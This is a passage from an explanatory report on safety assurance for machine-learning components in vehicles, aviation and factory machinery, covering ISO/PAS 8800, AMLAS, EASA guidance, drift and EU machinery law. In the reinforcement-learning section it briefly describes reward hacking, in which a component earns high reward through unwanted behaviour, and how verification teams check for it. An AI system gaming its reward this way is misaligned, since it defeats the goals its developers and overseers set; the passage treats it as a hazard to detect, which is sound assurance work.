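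ISO 26262 rates such an event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Abbaspour and colleagues rate this one S2, E2 and C2, which gives it the label "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. But ISO 21448 requires developers to further assess the remaining risk of any event with severity and controllability ratings above zero. A developer who used only ISO 26262 would have no reason to examine the network's mistakes.

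ISO 21448 lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk, which can be justified by one of several principles. One principle requires the new system to be at least as safe as an existing one, and another requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These can give different limits for the same car. For example, if an inexpensive second sensor would make the car much safer than a human driver, the second principle would set a stricter limit than the first.

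### From the vehicle to the network

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives requirements for a network that recognises traffic signs:

1. An analysis of the vehicle determines how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers divide this by the number of stop signs it will meet on 1,000 miles to get the permitted probability of missing one sign.
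3. The camera records each sign in many images, so they work out in how many of these the network must detect it.
4. They calculate the necessary distance from the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions.

The network must therefore detect stop signs in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of one. Hawkins gives no figures for the first two steps, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is enough. The requirement also counts images rather than signs, so a network can meet it whether it misses one image in twenty of every sign or every image of one sign in twenty.

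ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace each AI safety requirement to its origin, such as a vehicle requirement, a critical scenario or a known weakness of the model. They must also justify why the requirements are sufficient, and tell the vehicle's engineers if the model meets them for only some inputs.

Abbaspour and colleagues work through this for the motorway detector, using illustrative figures. They require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the detector makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The second condition is far stricter, but it may still be too weak. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. Their example of an overall target is one undesired event per million kilometres, so at most one error in a thousand may lead to such an event.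 A complete argument would need evidence that errors lead to undesired events this rarely.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes the safety argument in ISO/PAS 8800 as work that spans the whole life cycle of the AI system. In the design phase, developers justify their choice of AI technology and examine how the computer in the car differs from the one used in development. They link each AI safety requirement to requirements on the dataset, and vice versa. They then verify the AI system against its own requirements and validate it as part of the vehicle. After release, they monitor the system, re-evaluate the argument periodically, and reapprove any modified version before using it.

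The methods suit some kinds of AI better than others. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles, including the hazard that a model could delay steering, and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

### The six stages of AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. The University of York's method for the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) can be used in any industry. It has six stages, each with activities and a template argument with blanks for the developer to fill in. Paterson and colleagues use the same stop-sign detector as an example.

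| Stage | What the argument has to show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | Detect signs in 95% of images, place them within 1.2 metres, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model express these safety requirements in measurable terms | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog and glare |
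| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads do not have; add artificial images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training suit the requirements, and the model passes internal tests | A log records why the team chose a widely used detector |
| 5. Verification | The model also meets the requirements on data that its developers did not use | Extra images combine fog, low light and partly hidden signs |
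| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the requirements in the finished system | Repeat the tests after rounding the parameters for the car's computer |

A team may have to return to earlier stages several times. If tests on the verification images show that the component misses objects in fog, the team may need new data or different requirements.

The hardest step, in the second stage, is to justify that a mean average precision of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. This score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines missed signs, false detections and errors in position, so more accurate positions for some signs can offset a failure to detect others. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to provide that justification, but they list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. In the fifth stage, they recommend test data that over-represent difficult cases,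 so developers would have to weight the results before using them as evidence for a failure rate.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) takes the acceptable risk as an input from regulations or experts in the field. For the robot's camera, the budget of 9 × 10⁻⁷ would enter at the first stage. The fifth stage would then require evidence that the network meets that budget, and the maker would again need millions of test approaches to produce it.

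The method has helped developers find specific problems. When a team applied it to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team then revisited the hazard analysis behind the first stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence for a system that brakes for pedestrians, which indicates how much documentation a single component can require.

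### Changes for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error. A reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the component's parameters to increase the total reward. The component produces its own training data by acting, so there is no fixed dataset to check.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL. In the third stage, the developers write plans for training and internal testing, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The criteria for data now apply largely to the simulator, which must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the whole operating environment. The developers also record the reward function, and both teams look for reward hacking, where a component earns a high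 reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive only in reverse, which could endanger its load.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must also avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

| | Required | 1,000 internal trials | 500 random verification trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
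|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests, but testing under the separate verification plan showed that it missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the developers must return to the third stage of the process. The passes are less convincing than they look. With 1,000 trials, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%. The second requirement limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the teams compared that limit with an average of 15.9, which can include many missions above 20.

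### UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision, focuses mainly on assessing the developer's assurance case. The case must present claims, arguments and evidence for the whole vehicle, and an independent assessor checks them. Much of the standard lists topics and common oversights that the case must address. Developers also define indicators to measure while the vehicle is in use, so that they notice when a claim no longer holds. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate or a pass mark for road tests.

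A list of common oversights is useful because it draws on the experience of many projects. If a similar list for factories included "people partly inside containers", the camera's maker would have to account for a worker leaning into a crate.

### A battery gauge as a test case

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, tried out ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together on a network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is, a much simpler task than detecting people. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, which may overheat the battery. The worst hazard they identify is gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

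The network estimates the charge as a percentage from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature. Other researchers had trained it on six discharge cycles. A simple monitor without AI also receives the voltage and temperature, and blocks the estimate if using it could lead to dangerous overheating. Skoglund and colleagues assign the monitor to ISO 26262 and the network to ISO/PAS 8800.

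Under their safety requirement, the assessor has to check how the system handles signals that are stuck, shifted, oscillating or out of range, and especially whether such signals make the network underestimate the charge. The requirement contains no numbers, not even a maximum permitted error.

In the experiment, Skoglund and colleagues tested stuck signals by fixing one bit of an input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. Each measurement is stored as 64 bits, and they fixed bits 3 to 64 of each of the three inputs in turn, which makes 372 different faults. Fixing bit 12 at 1 turns a reading of 0.8 into 1.6, which a range check would catch because the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Fixing bit 10 at 0 turns the same reading into 0.05, which the check would accept.

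Faults in the voltage data disturbed the estimates most, followed by current and then temperature. With bits stuck at 0, the temperature data had the largest errors but affected the estimates least, so the size of an input error did not predict its effect. The effect also varied with the battery's charge. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 mattered mainly below about 44% charge, and fixing bit 12 of the current at 1 mattered mainly above about 73%. Testing these faults only on a half-full battery could have missed both effects.

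The results leave a gap in the evidence for the safety requirement. Skoglund and colleagues measured the size of each deviation but not its sign, so the results do not separate dangerous underestimates from overestimates. They also compared the disturbed estimates with the network's own undisturbed estimates rather than with the true charge. The network was trained only on discharging, although overcharging happens while charging, but they consider the results illustrative for charging too.

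The study leaves the effectiveness of the monitor to future work, along with other types of fault, data quality, monitoring in service and fallback strategies. Of these, the monitor matters most, because the safety argument relies on it whenever the network is wrong. If a voltage sensor sticks, the monitor may receive the same false reading as the network. The study therefore shows how to divide the work between two standards and which tests to run, but it does not provide a complete safety argument, even for a component with three inputs and an output that can be measured in a laboratory.

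### Whether good documentation shows that a product is safe

A developer can complete every step of such a process and still have a network that fails to detect people. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, report the criticism that GSN shows how an argument fits together but gives little help in judging whether its evidence is sufficient. Developers also sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly states that the processes and assurance cases proposed for machine learning had yet to define detailed criteria for the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 came out later, but the battery study still had no limit against which to judge its results.

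Supporters can answer that a written argument at least lets readers find its weak steps. In the case for the robot's camera, 30,000 approaches without a miss support a limit of one miss in 10,000. The sub-goal is 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the evidence is too weak by a factor of 1,250, and anyone who reads the two entries can work this out. The paper on AMLAS-RL provides a real example. Imrie and colleagues define outcome 2 as a collision and outcome 3 as reaching the goal, but swap the two in the formulas for their checking program. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The published results suggest that the program had the right numbers. A reader can find the error because the paper prints both the definitions and the formulas.

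Assurance 2.0, a newer method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes this kind of criticism a formal step. Developers add defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false, to the argument. For the camera, one defeater would be "The recordings contain nobody leaning into a crate". The maker would have to answer it with new evidence or openly accept the remaining risk. This counteracts the tendency to collect only favourable evidence, but it depends on someone thinking of the defeater.

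The reply is therefore convincing for gaps between a stated claim and its evidence, and much weaker for cases that nobody thought to list.

### Do assessors agree?

An explicit argument is also of limited use if one assessor accepts it and another rejects it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. They most commonly checked a case through review by colleagues, defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and comparison with checklists, and they named subjectivity as one obstacle. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that case authors often assume reviewers know the system as well as they do, and that reviewers may have to extract the argument from the documents before assessing it.

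Some methods, which might seem less subjective, assign a numerical degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and calculate the confidence in the top claim. Diemert and colleagues report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway mostly failed to reproduce the published examples of these methods and found some of the results implausible. The people interviewed also preferred qualitative methods.

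*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports how closely two assessors agreed on a related task, scoring 30 security controls from 0 to 3 using the same written criteria. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were at most one level apart in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where a document described a control but there was no separate proof of it to inspect. For example, a text might mention a security scan without showing that the software enforced it.

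Two assessors and 30 scores are a small sample, and scoring a control is easier than judging a whole safety argument. Still, the pattern of disagreement suggests that a standards committee should require the test record itself, such as the list of 30,000 approaches with their recordings, wherever an argument would otherwise only describe the test. Researchers could study safety arguments directly by planting a few flaws in the camera's assurance case and giving it to 20 assessors. The share of flaws each assessor finds, and how often the assessors reach the same verdict, would help a committee decide whether a single assessor is enough for PL d.

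## Frozen models, updates and continued learning

An assessor accepts the camera's assurance case for one set of parameters. The recorded approaches, the data checks and the tests on the camera's own computer all concern that set. If the parameters change, the evidence describes a network that is no longer in use.

In offline learning, developers train a network and freeze its parameters before putting it into service. In online learning, the network keeps adjusting its parameters while in service. TR 5469 allows only offline learning at usage levels A1 to C, the levels at which AI can affect the safety function. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, continuous improvement undermines verification because the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers have tested. Its chapter on automation is less strict than its table and only recommends that developers consider self-adapting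 systems "very carefully" at these levels. European machinery law describes such systems as having "self-evolving behaviour".

### The aviation guideline ED-324

Aviation committees have worked out the rules for frozen models in some detail. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American engineering association SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. The committee is now writing the new standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

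SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from annotated examples, and to models that do not adapt in use. The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. The slides present the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk while the technology is new.

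The draft also limits how critical the function may be. Aviation engineers assign functions development assurance levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. ED-324 goes no higher than C. Level B covers failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people on board. These levels do not convert into performance levels, but a robot arm can maim a worker, so an aircraft function whose failure could cause similar harm would probably be too critical for the guideline. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for A or B.

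Developers who follow the draft extend the V-model to a W, with one V for the learning and another for the implementation:

1. They define the "machine learning constituent", which is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs, and write requirements for it.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare them, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
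3. They design, train and optimise the model.
4. They check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data and the trained model meet them.
5. They turn the model into software or hardware under the existing aviation standards, and confirm that it still performs as it did after training.

The last check has to take place in the complete system or software, since engineers cannot verify it on the separate parts.

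In the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This suits a frozen model, because every aircraft with the same version behaves alike. It fits less well with the slides' other statement that safety in machine learning means performance at set thresholds with accepted errors. A network that misses one object in a thousand may meet its threshold, but few programmers would call it correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related objection from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which finds the draft too focused on the development process and wants evidence about the deployed model itself, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes.

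SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) followed from August to mid-September. The committee missed its June 2026 publication target, and EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Reports on human factors and information security, which the guideline leaves out, have the same target date. A collection of use cases and a gap analysis for reinforcement learning are due by 30 June 2027, and a second issue of the guideline is to include reinforcement learning.

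That second issue need not allow learning in flight, because developers can train a component by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it, as in AMLAS-RL.

### What EASA requires when something changes

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can judge applications without waiting for ED-324. It published the second issue of its own non-binding guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. For aircraft, EASA initially excludes levels A and B, as ED-324 does. It is stricter about air traffic systems, which use two other scales, both with 1 as the most critical level. The ED-324 draft goes up to level 2 on one scale and level 3 on the other, and EASA excludes both levels. A supplier could therefore follow ED-324 in full and still have a product that EASA's guidance excludes.

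EASA wants applicants to keep the collected data, the three datasets behind the frozen model and the data-processing tools under configuration control. An investigator can then trace which images and which version of a tool led to a particular network. EASA also lists which of its objectives apply again when somebody reuses an approved model. The second column of the table below shows what EASA's four types of change would mean for the robot's camera.

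| Type of change | For the robot's camera | Is the data work repeated? | Learning objectives that apply again, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | The camera goes into a second hall | Yes | 12 |
| Application | The network must also detect forklifts | Yes | 15 |
| Development environment | The maker switches to a newer version of the training software | Only a final check | 15 |
| Computer in use | The camera gets a faster chip | Only a final check | 0 |

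The third row is the most surprising because the task and data have not changed. But a model trained with different software may have different parameters, so the old test results no longer apply to it. A new chip leaves the trained model unchanged, and the work shifts to the implementation.

The list has no column for retraining the network for the same hall and task after it has failed to detect a person, though the camera's maker will probably need this update most often. Because retraining brings in new data, it should reopen at least as much as a move to a second hall does.

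EASA (2026) has since released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that act without human supervision. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA is developing binding rules separately. It proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second proposal was planned for 2026 to apply them to individual fields of aviation.

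The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, where a wrong output does little harm, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement shows that an authority can accept a frozen network at this level under existing procedures.

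### Data drift and concept drift

The factory can still change after the network is frozen. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because workers put on winter jackets, the operator installs new lamps, or crates arrive on low pallets and people crouch more often. In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. Suppose a faster drive means that the arm needs more distance to stop, so the safety engineer moves the edge of the zone outwards by half a metre. The correct output for an image of a worker standing just outside the old edge then changes from "carry on" to "stop".

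Data drift is a change in P(*x*) and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the image and *y* is the correct answer. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, but its example is an increase in machine speed that alters the safe distance while the inputs stay the same. The example is the better guide, and in that case a device that only examines images cannot detect that the safe distance has changed, because the images look the same.

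Ordinary change control can deal with changes that somebody decides to make. A standard can require the operator to reassess the network whenever the speed, load, zone or task changes. Data drift is harder to control this way because it can happen without anyone's approval, for example when people start wearing winter jackets.

### How drift detectors work

Some drift detectors track errors. The early drift detection method, which TR 5469 mentions, counts the correct answers between errors. If the errors become more closely spaced, it first gives a warning and then reports drift. It needs about 30 errors before it starts, and someone has to identify which answers were wrong. A camera that just meets its allowance of 9 × 10⁻⁸ misses per approach would take 330 million approaches to miss 30 people, or 3,800 years at ten approaches an hour.

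Other detectors compare the inputs with earlier ones, so they don't need the correct answers. Suppose 0.1% of approaches used to involve a crouching worker, and the camera's software counts these among the 240 approaches in a day. The expected count is 0.24 a day, rising to 1.2 if the share grows to 0.5% and to 12 if it grows to 5%. If approaches are independent, the alarm level has the following effects.

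| Alarm when a day has at least | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the share rises to 0.5% | Average delay if it rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crouching workers | 41 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 3 crouching workers | 17 months | 8 days | 1 day |
| 4 crouching workers | 24 years | 30 days | 1 day |

Any of these settings detects a large change within a day. Settings that give fewer false alarms take longer to detect the smaller change, and until then the arm keeps working under conditions nobody has assessed. False alarms also add up across machines, so a maker with a hundred cameras set to three workers would get one about every five days.

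The detector also measures only what its designer chose to count, so one that counts postures won't detect a new type of reflective suit. More general detectors compare the network's internal signals over time, but these signals can change for harmless reasons, such as a repainted floor. After a drift alarm, an engineer still has to find out whether the network now misses more people.

EASA recommends looking for drift in recorded data. This takes longer than an automatic alarm, but people can annotate the recordings and count actual misses. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA lists drift among the subjects that authorities should ask applicants about, but gives no maximum detection delay. A machinery standard could go further and require the maker to state what the detector measures, how often it gives false alarms, and how long it takes to detect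 a change of a stated size. A requirement to detect every dangerous drift would be a problem because nobody can list them all.

### Why retraining reopens the assessment

Retraining a network, the natural response to drift, can change its behaviour in cases the added data was not meant to affect, because nearly every parameter contributes to nearly every output.

A score with two parameters shows how an update that fixes one error can introduce another. Suppose the score is 0.6*c* + 0.4*m*, where *c* measures how compact an object looks and *m* how much it moves, and the arm stops when the score is above 0.5. A crate with *c* = 1 and *m* = 0 scores 0.6 and causes a needless stop. A crouching worker with *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.2 scores 0.68, so the arm correctly stops. The maker then adds images of crates, none of which show a person, to the training data, and training lowers the first parameter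 from 0.6 to 0.4. The crate now scores 0.4 and no longer stops the arm, but the crouching worker scores 0.48, so the arm keeps moving.

An updated network can miss fewer people overall but still miss some that the old one detected. Suppose the old network misses 20 of 100,000 recorded approaches and the new one misses 12. The new network may have corrected 15 of the old misses and added 7 of its own, since 20 − 15 + 7 = 12. If all seven are kneeling workers, the update has made the cell more dangerous for people who kneel there, such as those repairing the floor. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call such new errors "negative flips" and measure them in image classifiers whose newer versions were more accurate overall. They also developed training methods that reduce the number of negative flips but do not eliminate them. Their rates come from general collections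 of photographs and are weak evidence about a person detector in a factory, but the measure is easy to adopt. A standard could require the maker to run both versions on the same recordings and report every approach that only the new version misses.

This comparison does not replace the failure rate. A maker who updates the network every three months and tests each version in a hundred factories records about 2.2 million approaches before the next update. Even if the network misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, 15 times the allowance. Frequent updates keep the network suited to its surroundings but leave too little time to gather enough evidence about any one version.

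Recordings partly solve this problem. If the maker has stored 33 million approaches of 100 images each, a computer that processes 1,000 images a second can run a new version on all of them in 38 days, and ten computers need about four. This works for the camera, because its output does not affect how a worker walks up to the zone, but not for a learned planner, because people react differently when the arm moves differently. Once the developers have retrained the network on the misses they found, a run without misses on the same approaches is no longer independent evidence. Recordings made before the drift also do not represent the factory after it.

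### Changes approved in advance

A regulator could also approve a type of change before anybody makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices through a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

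For the camera, the plan might permit retraining with new images from the same hall, while the network's structure and task stay the same. The plan is only as good as the acceptance test that each new version must pass, and for a limit of one miss in 11 million approaches, that test takes as much work as the original one.

Some changes need much less evidence because they cannot cause new misses. If the maker lowers the stopping threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, every image that stopped the arm before will still stop it. The update will cause more needless stops, but the maker can count these within days. Adding a second detector that can also stop the arm also cannot cause new misses, provided it does not slow down the first. A committee could already allow such changes in advance, with a limit on needless stops so that annoyed staff do not bypass the device.

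Installing an update also needs rules. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for planning updates from the earliest stages of design and names two problems: knowing when an update is safe and noticing when one has failed. In the robot cell, a technician could load the new version only while the drive has no power, compare its checksum with the approved one, run a set of images with known answers, and keep the old version ready in case a check fails.

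### What learning in service would require

A network that learns in service makes such updates continually, with no engineer between training and use. The first problem is that it lacks a reliable source of correct answers. If the camera treated its own outputs as correct, it would record a missed worker as an empty floor and learn to repeat the mistake. A laser scanner could provide a check, but it detects crates as well as people. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that repeated reinforcement favours common observations over rare ones, but the camera most needs to improve on rare postures.

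The evidence would have to cover the learning procedure as well as its current result. A tester could let many copies of the camera learn under different conditions and examine the resulting networks, counting each copy's whole learning history as one trial. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one history in a thousand leads to an unsafe network, the tester would need 3,000 histories without an unsafe result, plus a test that can identify an unsafe network. Testing one network against the robot's limit takes millions of approaches.

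Alternatively, a program could check each new set of parameters before the camera uses it. Some of the 2026 competition's experiments allowed up to 1,000 seconds for each image. At that limit, checking 500 images on one computer could take almost six days. That might be acceptable for a monthly update but not for one every minute, and the proof would still cover only those 500 images and inputs close to them.

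The draft of EASA's third issue also allows evidence from "shadow operations", according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters. In the robot cell, a learning copy of the network could run beside the frozen one without controlling the arm. Engineers could then freeze the copy, test it and install it as an ordinary update. The copy would learn in the factory, but the safety function would use only parameters that engineers had examined.

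Online learning is easier to defend at usage level C, where a conventional safeguard such as the braking supervisor protects people whatever the learned planner does, but TR 5469 rules it out there too. One good reason is that the planner can change how often the safeguard has to act. Suppose a planner that used to reach the safeguard's limit once in 1,000 hours learns that working close to it saves time, and now reaches it ten times an hour. If the safeguard fails once in 1,000 demands, the rate of dangerous events rises from one in a million hours to one in a hundred hours.

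Before a standard could relax the rule at this level, the builder would have to show that the safeguard meets its required performance level even if the planner constantly pushes against the limits, and that nothing the planner learns can alter the safeguard's sensors, settings or braking distance. The planner would also have to explore only within those limits. Engineers can already test the first two conditions with the methods they use for conventional controls, and the supervisor enforces the third for any hazard its limits describe.

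## European machinery law ahead of its standards

From 20 January 2027, some safety devices that use machine learning will need approval from an outside assessor before anyone may sell them in the EU. The requirement comes from the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which replaces the Machinery Directive on that date. Committees have not finished the standards that assessors would need, and the regulation does not define the requirement's central term, "self-evolving behaviour".

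### Products that need an outside assessor

Most machine builders assess their own products, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Manufacturers of anything in Part A must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved for this work. The notified body can examine the design, approve the company's quality system or check each unit.

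Point 5 of Part A covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". A safety component here is sold separately, like the robot's camera, and can consist of software alone. Point 6 covers machines with a built-in system of the same kind that has not been sold separately. For these machines, only the built-in system needs the outside assessment.

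Part B lists products whose manufacturers do not need a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. These standards must be specific to the type of product and cover all the relevant legal requirements. Part B includes devices for detecting people.

### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

The camera's network does not change after training, but it could still fall within Part A. *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), includes a reply on this point, apparently from the European Commission's policy officer for machinery. It says that a system should count as "self-evolving" if nobody can predict how it will react, although this matters only for safety functions. The reply was to a participant in a February 2024 webinar for standards committees, who argued that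 the term means further learning during operation. Another answer explains that "fully or partially" sets no threshold and is there so that a manufacturer cannot escape the rule by pointing to some small manual adjustment.

This test is hard to apply to a frozen network, because an engineer can reproduce its behaviour exactly but cannot predict from its parameters whether it will detect a worker in a new posture. Another participant objected that if the law is about predictability, it should use that word and define it.

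The wording favours the narrow reading. "Evolving" normally means changing, and the binding essential safety requirements in Annex III mention a "learning phase" and the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour. The recitals also describe machines that can learn to perform new actions.

The purpose of the list favours the broad reading. A product type belongs in Part A if it presents a serious risk and, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. A frozen person detector meets both conditions. Annex III also prohibits machines from changing their own settings or rules where this could create a hazard. A safety function that keeps learning in service would have great difficulty complying, so on the narrow reading the entry would cover few products that anyone could legally sell.

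Intertek (2025), a testing company, supports the broad reading, which it says covers pre-trained image classifiers and frozen reinforcement learning. It argues that the Regulation applies to behaviour that emerged from learning, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it benefits if more products need them. But CEN (2023) had published a similar answer from an earlier webinar, saying that AI systems linked to safety functions would need type-examination, in which a notified body examines the design.

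The practical effect depends on how the network reaches the factory.

| | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells the camera separately | Part A: notified body required | Part B: notified body required unless a suitable harmonised standard covers the camera |
| The machine builder trains a network and builds it into the robot cell | Part A: notified body required for the built-in system | The builder assesses the cell alone, unless Annex I lists the machine for another reason |

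The camera's maker gains little from the narrow reading, because the existing specifications for camera-based protective devices do not cover a network that tells people from crates. The narrow reading matters much more to a builder who develops the same network in-house, because it removes the outside assessor.

A standards committee cannot settle the question, because the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) forbid harmonised standards to define legally relevant terms that the Regulation leaves undefined. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, experts from the member states and other interested parties endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the editorial group had not yet agreed on the text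 about AI in safety functions. National authorities will have to decide individual cases, and the EU Court of Justice has final authority.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for the risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness of "high-risk" systems. These requirements were originally going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, in addition to the Machinery Regulation.

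The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to it directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

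| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2026 | Deadline for the first machinery standards on self-evolving safety functions |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

Manufacturers will therefore work under the Machinery Regulation for up to 18 months without the added AI requirements. In the meantime, a high-risk system that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems". It is unclear how much this presumption will help in 2027, because most of those requirements will only enter Annex III through the delegated act.

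The first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and is also of limited use for testing a network. IBF Solutions reports that the EU cited it in its Official Journal on 14 October 2026. A camera maker can use it to organise development and complaint handling, but not to determine how many undetected workers are acceptable.

#### The new definition of a safety component

The Digital Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety" of people or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, automation or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

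The person detector clearly meets this definition. It is less clear whether a learned planner for the robot arm does. Its purpose is to move crates efficiently, and a conventional safeguard stops the arm if the planner makes a mistake. If the safeguard works whatever the planner does, the builder can argue that the planner's failure endangers nobody. Without the safeguard, the planner would be a safety component under the AI Act, even though it was not designed to protect people.

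An AI system used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product is also of a kind that requires outside assessment. According to the British government's memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), this includes products whose manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects which AI systems are high-risk. If a frozen network built into a robot cell is outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, it is not high-risk under this rule, and the new AI requirements will not apply to it either.

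### The gap in machinery standards

ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machinery, helps designers consider AI in a machine's general risk assessment. It deals with learned systems that work within specified limits, such as a planner that moves a robot arm inside a fixed area. It excludes AI in safety-related sensors and other safety-related parts of control systems, so it does not cover the camera.

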